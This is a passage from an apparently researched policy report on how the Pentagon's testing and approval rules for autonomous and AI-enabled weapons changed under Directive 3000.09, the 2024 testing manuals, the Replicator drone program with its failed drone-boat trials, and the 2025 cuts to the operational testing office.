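| Reach of the testing duties | No mention of purchasing routes | Every purchasing route, on or off the oversight list |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as intended | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Changes to a weapon that passed senior review | No rule on repeating the review | New review if the algorithms, missions, settings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
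| Exempt defensive weapons | Those defending crewed bases and vehicles on the spot | Also networked weapons at a distance, and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Request for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four |

The testing requirement in the first row matters most for a cheap AI drone. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires realistic developmental and operational testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the military buys it and whether or not the operational testing office oversees it. The Army's drone must therefore be tested this way even though it is a middle-tier program that is missing from the oversight list. The directive also defines fielding as any operational use, so the Army can't avoid the second senior review by sending a drone to war as a prototype.

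Scharre thinks the most significant clarification is the glossary's new definition of "specific target group." A semi-autonomous weapon may attack such a group if an operator has chosen it, but people disagreed about what counted as a group under the 2012 text. The 2023 text limits the term to a particular set of targets, such as one formation of tanks. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if a soldier sends it against a column he has located, but autonomous, and probably in need of senior review, if he sends it to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley.

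Program offices must now also document why they believe a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. They can take questions to a new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which includes representatives of the policy, acquisition and research chiefs, the lawyers, the Joint Staff, the chief AI office and the operational testing office. Horowitz said the group's job was to "put the paper package together" for the senior officials; it does not make decisions itself.

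Congress had earlier split the acquisition chief's office in two, which also changed who approves. The research chief now takes part in the review before development, and the acquisition chief takes part in the review before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the chairman in both. The research chief oversees developmental testing but votes only on the plan, before there are test results to review.

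Some of the edits changed which weapons are exempt from special approval. The 2012 text exempted a supervised autonomous weapon only if it was in the same place as the people it defended. The 2023 text also exempts networked weapons that defend a base from another location, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. All of these may target only equipment. Scharre points out that the military can now put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle without special approval, which it could not do before. The exemption for defending crewed sites still covers only sudden or massed attacks, but the one for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit.

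Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work." His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has a cannon to protect itself. If the dog wandered near crewed enemy tanks, it could fight them without a prior senior review. That reading stretches the text, but the exemption does not limit how far from its vehicle, or how early, a weapon may defend it.

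The 2012 text also required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. The new text omits that sentence. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would now have an autonomous mode, so it would need senior review unless another exemption applied. But testers no longer have an explicit rule to check a weapon against when it loses contact, which jamming often causes on the battlefield.

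### The waiver

The deputy secretary may waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need." Under the 2012 text, the three reviewing officials had to request the waiver. Now any one of the four officials involved can request it. The clause sets no time limit and doesn't define urgent need.

The 2012 directive's clause also said that a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 clause omits this, but another paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. The waiver does not cover the testing duties either, so on paper a deputy secretary who wants to field a weapon quickly can skip the approvals but not the tests. A program that uses the urgent-need purchasing route might still get relief from testing rules under the separate law for that route.

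### Human Rights Watch's objections

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called the new directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. They want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control or target people. By their count, more than 70 countries also see a need for new treaty rules. The directive bans nothing, so no improvement to its testing rules would have satisfied them. Human Rights Watch also examined the directive's wording closely, and a Pentagon official, whom the group does not name, answered several of its points at the January 30 briefing.

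One was about replacing "shall" with "will," which could make a duty sound like a prediction. The official said the change merely followed the department's style guide, which is convincing because the guide does tell writers not to use "shall."

Another concerned "unintended engagement," the failure that the directive exists to prevent. The 2012 definition covered force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The 2023 definition covers force *against* people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and Human Rights Watch feared that this no longer included a strike that hit its intended target but also wrecked a nearby water plant. The official replied that the aim was to broaden the term. The objection is weaker than it looks because the group left out the second half of the new definition, which also counts "unacceptable levels of collateral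 damage."

The group also noticed that the drafters had cut several references to loss of "control." The official said they did so for technical accuracy and because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. In several places, the new text refers instead to unauthorized parties "interfering" with the weapon. This standard may be harder to test, since an enemy can jam or fool a drone without taking control of it.

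Human Rights Watch had a stronger case against the phrase "sufficient confidence," which it counted six times in the 2023 text and which is weaker than "ensure." The weaker wording is defensible because no test can ensure that a weapon works. Even 299 missions without a failure show only 99% reliability, at 95% confidence. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. It makes the research chief responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability," which Scharre welcomed as a step toward an answer, but it sets no threshold itself.

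Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the added detail in the rewritten directive would give program managers "a green light," because they would now know how to win approval. Scharre agreed that the rewrite made the process usable. Critics of autonomous weapons consider that a fault in the directive. The Pentagon made approval quicker without asking for less evidence, at least for weapons that still need senior review.

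### The Responsible AI strategy and the chief AI office

The 2023 directive also reinforced work the Pentagon had begun elsewhere. In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. After Hicks's memorandum of May 2021, a council of officials wrote the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, published in June 2022. According to Breaking Defense, it is meant to turn the principles into evaluation criteria, research priorities and reusable code.

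"Reliable" has the most to do with testing. It means that an AI system has "explicit, well-defined uses" and is tested for those uses as long as it is in service. If the Army defines the drone's use as finding tanks in open desert by day, a commander who flies it over a snowy town at night is using it in conditions the tests did not cover. "Governable" is also fairly easy to test, because it requires that people can disengage a system that misbehaves. "Equitable" calls for deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias, and it is much less clear what would count as a failure in a tank detector.

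The directive required all AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with both the principles and the strategy, and senior reviewers had to check for this, among other things. It also required the research chief and the chief AI office to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for putting both into practice. Without such requirements, a program manager would have struggled to show compliance. Auditors later examined how far the Pentagon had carried out the strategy.

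The chief AI office has a supporting role. It issues guidance on how to test AI, defines what makes a requirement testable, and develops common tools with the research chief and the operational testing office. Its software libraries for finding fragile models and mislabeled data are part of this work, as is its Responsible AI toolkit, a set of assessments that a project team works through during a product's life, leaving a record others can check. The office advises the Secretary and has a seat on the working group, but the directive gives it no power to block a weapon.

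Most of this is advice. In a webinar on the AI testing guidebook, CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, explained that instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks explain how to meet them. Its slides still listed the new instruction on developmental testing as a future document. The binding document on operational testing had come out a few months earlier.

### The December 2024 manuals

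On December 9, 2024, the Department of Defense's operational testing office issued an instruction and five manuals. The instruction, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), replaced the operational and live-fire parts of a 2020 document. One manual, *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), replaced a 2017 guidebook, turning guidance on test plans into a requirement. Another, Manual 5000.101, covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems and applies to every purchasing route. Its stated purpose is to implement the policy in Directive 3000.09 and the new instruction, with no mention of competition with China.

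For the Army's drone, the Department of Defense manual would work roughly as follows.

1. The program manager and the testers shape the contract so that the government gets access to the training data, the model's architecture and trained parameters, and the training methods. Without those rights, testers would have to take the maker's own results on trust.
2. The test team brings in experts on AI. The program manager appoints a "trusted agent," who helps the testers build and maintain their data.
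3. The team writes a test strategy, scaled to the risk of the mission. It has to include short documents on where the data came from and on what the model can and cannot do, along with performance measures, a method for evaluating the soldier and drone together, and a plan for monitoring the drone in service.
4. Developers and testers prepare the data. They share one test set so that both score the model in the same way. The independent set that only testers see should reflect realistic scenarios, allow for faulty inputs and grow over time.
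5. Testers evaluate the model as part of the drone. They may also test it alone, but that is optional. They have to consider whether it got worse when engineers compressed it to fit the drone's small processor.
6. In operational tests, testers record anything unexpected and explain why the results should hold across the full range of conditions in which the Army means to use the drone. They also evaluate it against the five ethical principles.
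7. After fielding, the program manager applies criteria, written in advance, for when new tests are due. Testers help detect data drift, which is when the pictures the drone sees gradually stop resembling those on which it learned. They also support ways to shut the AI off or go back to an earlier version.

The performance measures in the third step include accuracy, precision and recall. Testers need all three, because a maker who reported only accuracy and recall could make a system with many false alarms look excellent. The drone over the town with 20 tanks among 1,000 vehicles flagged 19 tanks and 49 other vehicles. Its recall (the share of real tanks it found) and its accuracy (the share of all vehicles it classified correctly) were both 95%, but its precision (the share of its alarms that were right) was only 28%.

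The manual doesn't set a minimum precision or number of missions the drone must fly. The model has to reach the performance levels in the program's own requirements, so whoever writes those requirements largely sets the pass mark. There are decent reasons to let the standard vary by program, since a jammer that wrongly targets a truck does less harm than a missile that does. But an official under pressure could also lower the pass mark without breaking any rule in the manual.

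Enforcement of the manual depends on whether a program is on the oversight list. For listed programs, the Director must approve the test plan and any exception to the manual. The Director may list a program because of its cost, because Congress or the Pentagon takes a strong interest in it, or because it provides a critical combat capability. Programs off the list must also follow the manual, but they answer to the service that wanted the weapon.

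The manual also does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, because the test procedures for it are the most mature. The office promised to update the manual when procedures for the other two mature. The manual does, however, tell testers to plan for "hallucinations," which are a fault of generative models. The excluded systems remain under the general instruction, and under Directive 3000.09 if they are part of a weapon, but a program manager who wants to field one has fewer specific rules to meet.

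### Tighter or looser?

In this period, the written rules on testing became stricter, while those on senior approval loosened in a few cases. The testing rules matter more for most military AI. Drones that wait for a soldier's approval and software that sorts images never needed senior review, but after 2024 both fell under a manual with detailed requirements for data, models and users. The looser approval rules affect only some supervised defensive weapons and any systems a deputy secretary decides are urgent.

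Scharre could find support in these texts, and so could Flournoy's group. Programs now had to produce evidence specific to AI, as Flournoy and her colleagues had hoped. But the texts set no thresholds for passing and gave independent testers approval power only over programs on a list. Someone with Scharre's worries would expect a deadline to weaken testing through those gaps. The official reasons for the changes did not include a race with China. The closest was the phrase about the security environment, which accompanied a directive that added more testing duties than it removed.

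The Pentagon issued all of these rules on its own authority and can rewrite them the same way. Since the defense act for fiscal year 2024, Congress has required the Secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain the reasons. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the two reviews, the waiver and the working group as policy. A presidential memorandum that year ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

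## The Replicator drone program, 2023–2025

On August 28, 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, an effort to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems would operate in several domains, including the air and the sea, and would be "attritable," meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. Hicks wanted them to help overcome what she called China's biggest advantage, mass: "More ships, more missiles, more people" (quoted in Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, *Is Replicator Replicable?*, 2025).

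Officials had barely mentioned China when they rewrote the testing rules. Here China was the main stated reason, and it came with a number and a date. Hicks had other reasons too. Hicks and Sherman, in *Move Fast and Scale*, recall decades of slow purchasing and of resistance to drones inside the armed services, and say she hoped one visible success would change how the whole Pentagon buys things. (Aaron Sherman was her speechwriter, so this is the founders' version.)

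Hicks announced the number of drones and the deadline before she had chosen any systems. A team under Michael Horowitz, whose office also ran the policy on autonomous weapons, had made a first estimate of whether enough nearly finished drones existed. Hicks told few people beforehand, partly to prevent anyone from weakening the plan. Testers would therefore be working to a public deadline that had been set without their results.

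### Choosing and buying the drones

The armed services nominated candidates, and Hicks approved them through a steering group that she chaired with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, coordinated the daily work. Hicks approved the first batch in December 2023, and the Pentagon announced part of it in May 2024. It announced part of a second batch that November, which focused more on software that lets different machines communicate and work together.

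Haley and colleagues quote the selection criteria from the Pentagon's 2025 budget request. Regional commanders had to need the system, its maker had to have a way to produce it in quantity, and the technology had to be mature or capable of maturing in time. That last phrase allowed systems still in development. Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-ranking official, said at an August 2025 panel, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), that some of the money went to systems ready to scale up and some went to bets on new ones that might not work out.

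Hicks put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports that, for the first year, the Pentagon asked to shift $300 million from other programs and secured $200 million in new appropriations. Hicks and Sherman write that the public figure for that year was deliberately lower than the real one. Some of the money came from budget lines for testing and experimentation, but the share that paid for tests isn't public.

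DIU bought much of the technology through a short competition followed by an "other transaction," a type of contract exempt from most federal purchasing regulations. Companies had about ten days to submit five pages or fifteen slides. Those with the best submissions pitched in person, and DIU then aimed to negotiate a contract within two or three months. Weapons bought this way are still subject to any tests that Directive 3000.09 requires.

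### The evidence before selection

The Pentagon has named only some of the systems. Most public information about their earlier record comes from Haley and colleagues, the Brookings panel and Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

| System | Type | Record before selection |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Flying munition that circles until it attacks | Unveiled in 2020; already in use by the Army and in Ukraine |
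| Ghost-X | Small reconnaissance drone | On a Pentagon list of approved drones; an earlier Ghost had struggled with Russian jamming |
| C-100 | Small reconnaissance drone | On the same approved list |
| Altius-600 | Flying munition that circles until it attacks | Armed version announced in 2022; maker sent about 100 Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023 |
| Drone boats | Uncrewed surface vessels | Little public record |
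| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Low-cost long-range strike | Still partly in development |

The Switchblade has the best record of these systems, yet Kumar recalled that its maker was still producing it in single digits. A weapon can therefore be called "mature" before it is made in large numbers. A munition that works when engineers build a few at a time may have new faults when a factory builds hundreds, so increasing production calls for more testing.

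Military units may use a drone on the approved list, but its listing doesn't show that it can find vehicles under jamming. The war in Ukraine is a harsher test than any range, but the public learns most of the results from the manufacturers. Anduril, which makes the Ghost and the Altius, said that everyone had trouble with jamming early in the war and that the Ghost-X, which reached the front in December 2023, had fixed the problem. Its founder said Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment on either drone.

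### Who tested the drones afterwards

Kumar told the Brookings audience that each part of the Pentagon kept its usual job and did it faster. The services ran the purchases, regional commanders worked out how to use the drones, and the research and engineering office led the strategies for testing and experimentation. That office normally oversees developmental testing, so Replicator does not seem to have set up a separate, easier test system.

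Much of the learning from ordinary users came after delivery. T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the first phase of Replicator at DIU, described a visit in May 2025 from the commander of an Army brigade that had received Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s. The commander had found them among his most lethal weapons in recent exercises. His staff then spent about an hour going through what still needed fixing. General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, had expected something like this when he said the small drones would let soldiers "rapidly experiment, learn and innovate" (The Washington Times, 2024).

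This kind of feedback is valuable and hard to get on a test range, but it came when the brigade already had the drones. An operational test before fielding would have given someone the chance to say the list was too long.

Software needed a different kind of testing. Replicator's managers tried to buy it separately from the hardware, so that several companies could improve it quickly and put it on many kinds of drone. DIU and its partners spent about six months gathering scattered test and operational data for developers to use, and then tested the software in increasingly complex trials. Kumar said that the difficulty jumps when more than about 30 machines are controlled together. If she is right, a hundred good runs with one boat are weak evidence of how a fleet of 40 will behave.

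The separation also made faults harder to trace. Haley and colleagues point out that when one company builds the boat and another writes the program that steers it, each has a reason to blame the other after an accident. Some manufacturers preferred to control both, arguing that this makes a system more reliable. They had an obvious commercial interest in making that argument, though the later trials at sea gave it some support.

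### What Hicks cut and what ran in parallel

The clearest cut was to the process for approving requirements, which can take up to two years and in which the Joint Staff confirms that the military needs a new capability. Hicks announced Replicator without a formal requirement, and DIU later asked the Joint Staff to find existing requirements that matched. Officials gave the deadline as the reason, and justified the deadline by pointing to China.

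Other approvals were handled in parallel. Hicks explained in August 2024 that a regional command, the Joint Staff and a service would normally each verify a requirement in turn and pass a memo to the next office. For Replicator, she said, they settled it together on a secure call. She insisted that this was not "acquisition malpractice" and that it differed from "concurrency," the practice of producing a weapon before its design is finished.

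Her distinction holds up for the approvals, because three offices that check the same document on one call see as much evidence as they would in three separate weeks. It holds up less well for production. Kumar described increasing Switchblade production while battlefield feedback was still arriving, and adapting the munition "as things are coming off the production line." That is a mild form of concurrency, and it may be sensible for a cheap munition already in combat use, because waiting for a perfect version has drawbacks too. Hicks and Sherman also admire the armored trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq, and quote GAO's approving description of a program that produced, tested and fielded its vehicles concurrently.

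No public account identifies a planned test that Replicator's managers canceled. Haley and colleagues warn that fast purchasing "may also preclude extensive safety testing," but they present this as a general risk and give no example. The three researchers were well placed to hear of a canceled test, since one had worked at DIU and they interviewed 29 people in the Pentagon, Congress, industry and universities. But much of the program is secret, so someone who knew of one might still have kept quiet.

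Replicator faced a shortage of places to test. Many military ranges lie in national airspace, where the Federal Aviation Administration's rules limit swarms and flights beyond the operator's sight. Officials also restrict jamming because it can interfere with other people's signals. The Navy's test areas are calmer than the waters where the boats would fight, and simulators that can run many companies' software are expensive and scarce. The shortage made it harder to verify that systems met their contract requirements, and it strained the schedule. It isn't known how often Replicator waited for a range or accepted an easier test.

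### Senior review and the operational testing office

It is also unknown whether any Replicator weapon needed senior review. The Ghost-X and C-100 are reconnaissance drones and wouldn't need it in that role. A Switchblade wouldn't need it either if a soldier chooses each target. The most likely candidates are in the second batch. An official said software for that batch would help systems collaborate "to create lethal effects" against changing threats. If that software selects targets, a weapon that uses it may count as autonomous.

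The Pentagon has not said that it reviewed such a weapon or waived the review. As deputy secretary, Hicks was the official who could waive the review for urgent military need, but she also sponsored Replicator, so she would have been judging requests for her own program. Horowitz knew the policy as well as anyone and advised her from the start, so the team is unlikely to have forgotten it. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed consistency with Directive 3000.09 among the questions for Congress.

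The operational testing office's role is not much clearer. Hicks and Sherman mention the testing community only in passing, as one of many groups whose separate approvals can slow a program. They don't say that the office approved a plan or ran a trial. The best evidence of its role comes from senators who wanted it to do more.

### What Congress and the Inspector General learned

In August 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended full funding for Replicator. It also wrote that the selected programs "would benefit from the development of robust test and evaluation master plans" or something similar, to ensure the ideas were technically feasible. The committee wanted the head of DIU to work with the services and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to make sure the plans were adequate and fully funded. DefenseScoop's *Senate appropriators recommend ‘full funding’ for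 Replicator* (2024) reported that the committee also thought the Pentagon had apparently not finished working out the doctrine, training and organization the drones would require.

The Pentagon began delivering the first systems in May 2024, and three months later the committee that funds them was still asking for test plans. Plans may have existed, but if so, the senators evidently found them inadequate. Pentagon officials partly agreed. A senior official had told reporters in May that the department still had to refine how it would use the drones and make sure it was adequately testing their effects in large numbers.

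The bill would have required the Pentagon to brief Congress on each selected system's test plan within 60 days of enactment. Congress never passed a regular defense appropriation for that year, so the deadline never took effect. House appropriators separately requested a detailed plan for the second batch (DiNardo, 2024, *House appropriators want Replicator tranche 2 investment plans, push DIU funding*).

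The Congressional Research Service asked whether Replicator's drones had the range to fight across the Pacific and could cope with the weather there, both of which tests could show. It also asked whether Congress knew enough about the program to oversee it. Some members of Congress had complained that they struggled to get information. Hicks and Sherman reply that DIU took part in dozens of briefings to committees, members and staff, and that those who heard the classified details were often the quickest to support the program.

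The official reason for the secrecy was that Hicks wanted China to know the drones were coming without learning which ones or how many. Pentagon officials wrote a classification guide for the program in spring 2024 and from then on released only selected names. DIU pressed for more announcements to encourage private investors, but lost some of those arguments.

In July 2024, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General began evaluating how effectively the services and DIU had chosen systems to meet the needs of Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead U.S. forces in a war with China. Its report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), is dated September 2, 2025, days after the program's deadline. The report is entirely classified, with no redacted version, so the public can't tell whether the evaluators looked at test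 results or what they concluded about them. More than four months after that date, the Congressional Research Service still described the investigation as ongoing.

### Hundreds by August 2025

The exact number of systems delivered is classified. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that current and former officials suggested it was in the hundreds at the end of the two years, against a goal of "multiple thousands." Allen said at Brookings that hundreds had reached troops by the time he left in early summer and that thousands more were on contract. He counted that as "mission accomplished," which is generous if the mission was to field thousands by August. Haley and colleagues cite a DIU official who said the Pentagon had received hundreds of Switchblades, so the Switchblade, the most proven system, probably made up a good part of the total.

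Hicks and Sherman say that the program was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025 and that they don't know what happened afterwards. Late funding is one possible cause, since Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late and passed no regular budget for 2025. Factories may also have been too slow, or the software may not have been ready. If anyone held back drones because they had failed a test, that would be good evidence that testers could still resist the deadline, but no public source says this happened.

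The Washington Times (2025) reported that Replicator's supporters saw its more important purpose as changing how the Pentagon buys technology. Hicks had named this as a goal from the beginning, though it is much harder to fail at than a delivery target.

In the second half of 2025, the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, describing the move as a transition of proven capabilities. The Wall Street Journal cited delays, and a summary of its report by the radio station WJBC said the group had less than two years to deliver. *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion article in Defense One, adds that Replicator had lacked a permanent home and steady funding. The new group began with $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and later requests were far larger.

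The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the entire Replicator portfolio had gone to the group. But the second phase, which bought defenses against small drones, had gone to a separate task force that August. In December 2025 the head of Indo-Pacific Command said the original effort was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it.

### Failed trials at sea and in the air

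Several trials went badly in 2025. In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that depended on Lattice, Anduril's control software. The boats rejected their inputs and stopped, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that there had been continuous safety violations and that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software settings immediately. The Wall Street Journal saw the report, and Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces the passage.

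Within about two months, the Navy had two more accidents, according to *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters article republished by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In one, a support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water. In July, off California, a drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. One was made by BlackSea and the other by its rival Saronic.

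A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a mix of human error and software failure, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. Some manufacturers had wanted to avoid linking different companies' products in this way. DIU, which had acquired technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment on the accidents. A Pentagon spokesperson called the tests part of a "competitive and iterative approach."

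The full list of Replicator systems is secret, so it isn't certain how many of these boats belonged to the program. But the link is fairly strong. Replicator helped the Navy buy drone boats and the software to coordinate them, and Kumar, describing that software work, mentioned that the testers were "blowing up some boats."

Two of the drone models chosen for Replicator also had trouble in testing, though Reuters does not connect the tests to the program. A Ghost-X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany in early 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. An Army spokesman praised the drone's performance in several climates but said its power management needed work in extreme cold. Late that year, two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in Florida, one after nosediving 8,000 feet. Anduril called the failures "isolated examples"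 across hundreds of tests and described its problems with the Altius, the Ghost and Lattice as an unavoidable part of development.

### Was testing rushed, or was it finding faults?

Kumar defended the boat trials by saying "that's what testing is." She has a point. The faults turned up in trials rather than in a war, no one is reported to have been seriously hurt, and DIU later stopped paying for one of the products. A test program that never breaks anything is probably too easy. If reporters treat every crash as a scandal, program managers will learn to run easier demonstrations, from which the next buyer will learn less.

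This defense is harder to apply to the sailors' report. The sailors objected to how the trial was run and to what the contractor had told them, not to the boats' failure. The July event was also meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats, an odd purpose for a test of software that still had trouble keeping boats from hitting each other.

The order of events is the better argument that the Navy was moving too fast. It had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month, while the software meant to run them in groups was still failing at basic tasks. Ukraine's drone boats are mostly remote-controlled and have done great damage to Russia's fleet, so a boat may be worth having before it can steer itself. But the Navy was buying boats for swarms that would operate without human command, and it had not yet shown that those swarms worked.

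The significance of the two Altius crashes depends on how many comparable flights the drones made, which nobody has published. If the crashes were the only failures in 300 comparable and independent flights, the Air Force could claim at least about 98% reliability with 95% confidence. With only ten such flights, it could claim at least about 49%. Anduril said that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no results, and Reuters could not find out how many flights had failed. On the day of the Air Force test, the Pentagon announced another purchase of the drones worth up to $50 million, under a contract that also covers testing and training.

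The public record therefore contains evidence that production ran ahead of testing, mainly for the boats and their software, but no evidence of skipped tests like those in the V-22 program. Production outpacing testing in a program whose leaders had named China and a date is part of what Scharre feared, though without test records from similar programs that had no deadline, there is no way to tell whether the deadline was responsible. Flournoy's group could point to the Switchblade, which had the strongest record of earlier use and was among the first systems to reach troops. It was also one of the oldest designs, so its maker had had longer to test it and prepare to build it.

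## Staff and money for independent testing, 2021–2026

On May 27, 2025, three months before Replicator's deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational testing office to cut its civilian staff to 30. His order did not change the written rules on testing AI. Under those rules, the office approves the test plans of every program on its oversight list, and the cut would leave fewer staff to review them.

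### The memo and its reasons

Hegseth's memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025) allowed the office 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Only one of the civilians could belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career officials. Civilians beyond those 30 would get a layoff notice within seven days and go on administrative leave. Hegseth sent staff on the payroll of the Army, Navy or Air Force back to those services, which could decide which of the positions to keep. Contracting officers had a week to end all contractor support. After 60 days, the office could ask for contractors if it still thought it needed them, and the deputy secretary would review the request.

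Hegseth put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge. The law calls for a Senate-confirmed Director, but Quade was still signing as acting director in the office's March 2026 annual report. The laws that protect the Director's independence didn't prevent any of this. Hegseth didn't change the Director's legal powers, but he removed most of the staff who help the Director use them.

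The memo's main justification is an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. He also said he wanted troops to "get what they need faster," DefenseScoop reported. Neither China nor AI appears in the memo, and the nearest it comes to strategy is a reference to an "America First defense strategy." The official reasons were therefore efficiency and speed. The race argument is also a case for speed, but linking it to this order would require other evidence.

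Cost-cutting is a rival explanation for the cuts. Quade told Senator Elizabeth Warren in August 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had been involved in the internal review. A year later, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, were still asking Hegseth which studies the cuts were based on and who had calculated the savings (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Others suspected that officials wanted less scrutiny of Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense system, but CNN reported a denial that the decision was related to it.

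The office's work overlaps somewhat with that of the services, which have their own operational testers, and of the Pentagon's research chief, who oversees developmental testing. But officials told CNN that the office has a unique position as an independent auditor of equipment across all the services, and that it can't shut a program down when it finds a problem. In Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a research institute, wrote that the military staff who run the tests "ultimately answer to the service" that wants the weapon. Congress created the office because it didn't trust the services to judge their own weapons, so this outside reviewer is harder to call redundant than a second set of testers inside the Army would be.

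### How many people the office lost

GAO's review of the reorganization, published on June 30, 2026, lists the authorized civilian posts in each part of the office just before the memo, just after it, and in January 2026.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
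| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By this count the office lost two-thirds of its civilian posts in a month, and half of them were still gone the following January.

Other totals differ because they count different people. In 2025, Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reported 94 staff before the cut, 82 of them civilians. The memo left room for 45 people, including military staff, and the drop from 94 to 45 is the "more than 50%" cut that a defense official described at the time. (The 45 civilian posts of January 2026 are a separate count that happens to match.) CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* counted 118 civilian employees before the cut, which is probably where the often-repeated figure of 74% comes from.

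GAO also reported the highest total, 126 authorized civilian positions before the memo, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. That is 37 more than the table shows. The most likely explanation is that the larger number includes people who were employed by the services or worked in bodies under the office, since Hegseth's memo dealt with both groups separately and GAO's table has no line for them. From either starting point, the number of authorized civilian posts fell to 30 and later rose to 45.

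Staffing recovered unevenly. Cyber assessment got back to nine of its ten posts, while land warfare had only five of its original 19. The Army's hypothetical drone would probably go to the land warfare staff, so about a quarter as many people as before would be available to work on its test plan and others. Military Times (2026) reports that the office also closed two directorates, one of which had handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. That directorate would probably have kept the rules on testing AI up to date, and the office had promised to extend its AI manual to generative AI and reinforcement learning once test methods for them matured.

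Hegseth's order also eliminated the office's deputy directors, who had belonged to the Senior Executive Service and ranked roughly level with a two-star general. GAO found that the deputies had provided continuity when administrations and directors changed, and that their rank had affected how seriously the services took the office. The office added their duties to the existing jobs of its action officers, the staff who follow individual programs. The office's director told GAO of plans to turn these jobs into senior supervisory positions, which would help but would still rank below the old posts.

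The office issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025. Congress had not passed a budget on time, and in November a stopgap spending law paused layoffs across the government, which may have limited the damage to the office.

### The Institute for Defense Analyses

Much of the office's technical work came from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research center that the Pentagon funds. In June 2025, IDA's president, the retired general Norton Schwartz, told staff that the Pentagon had terminated all of IDA's tasks for the office. He wrote that IDA could not maintain its current workforce size without the money, according to CBS News.

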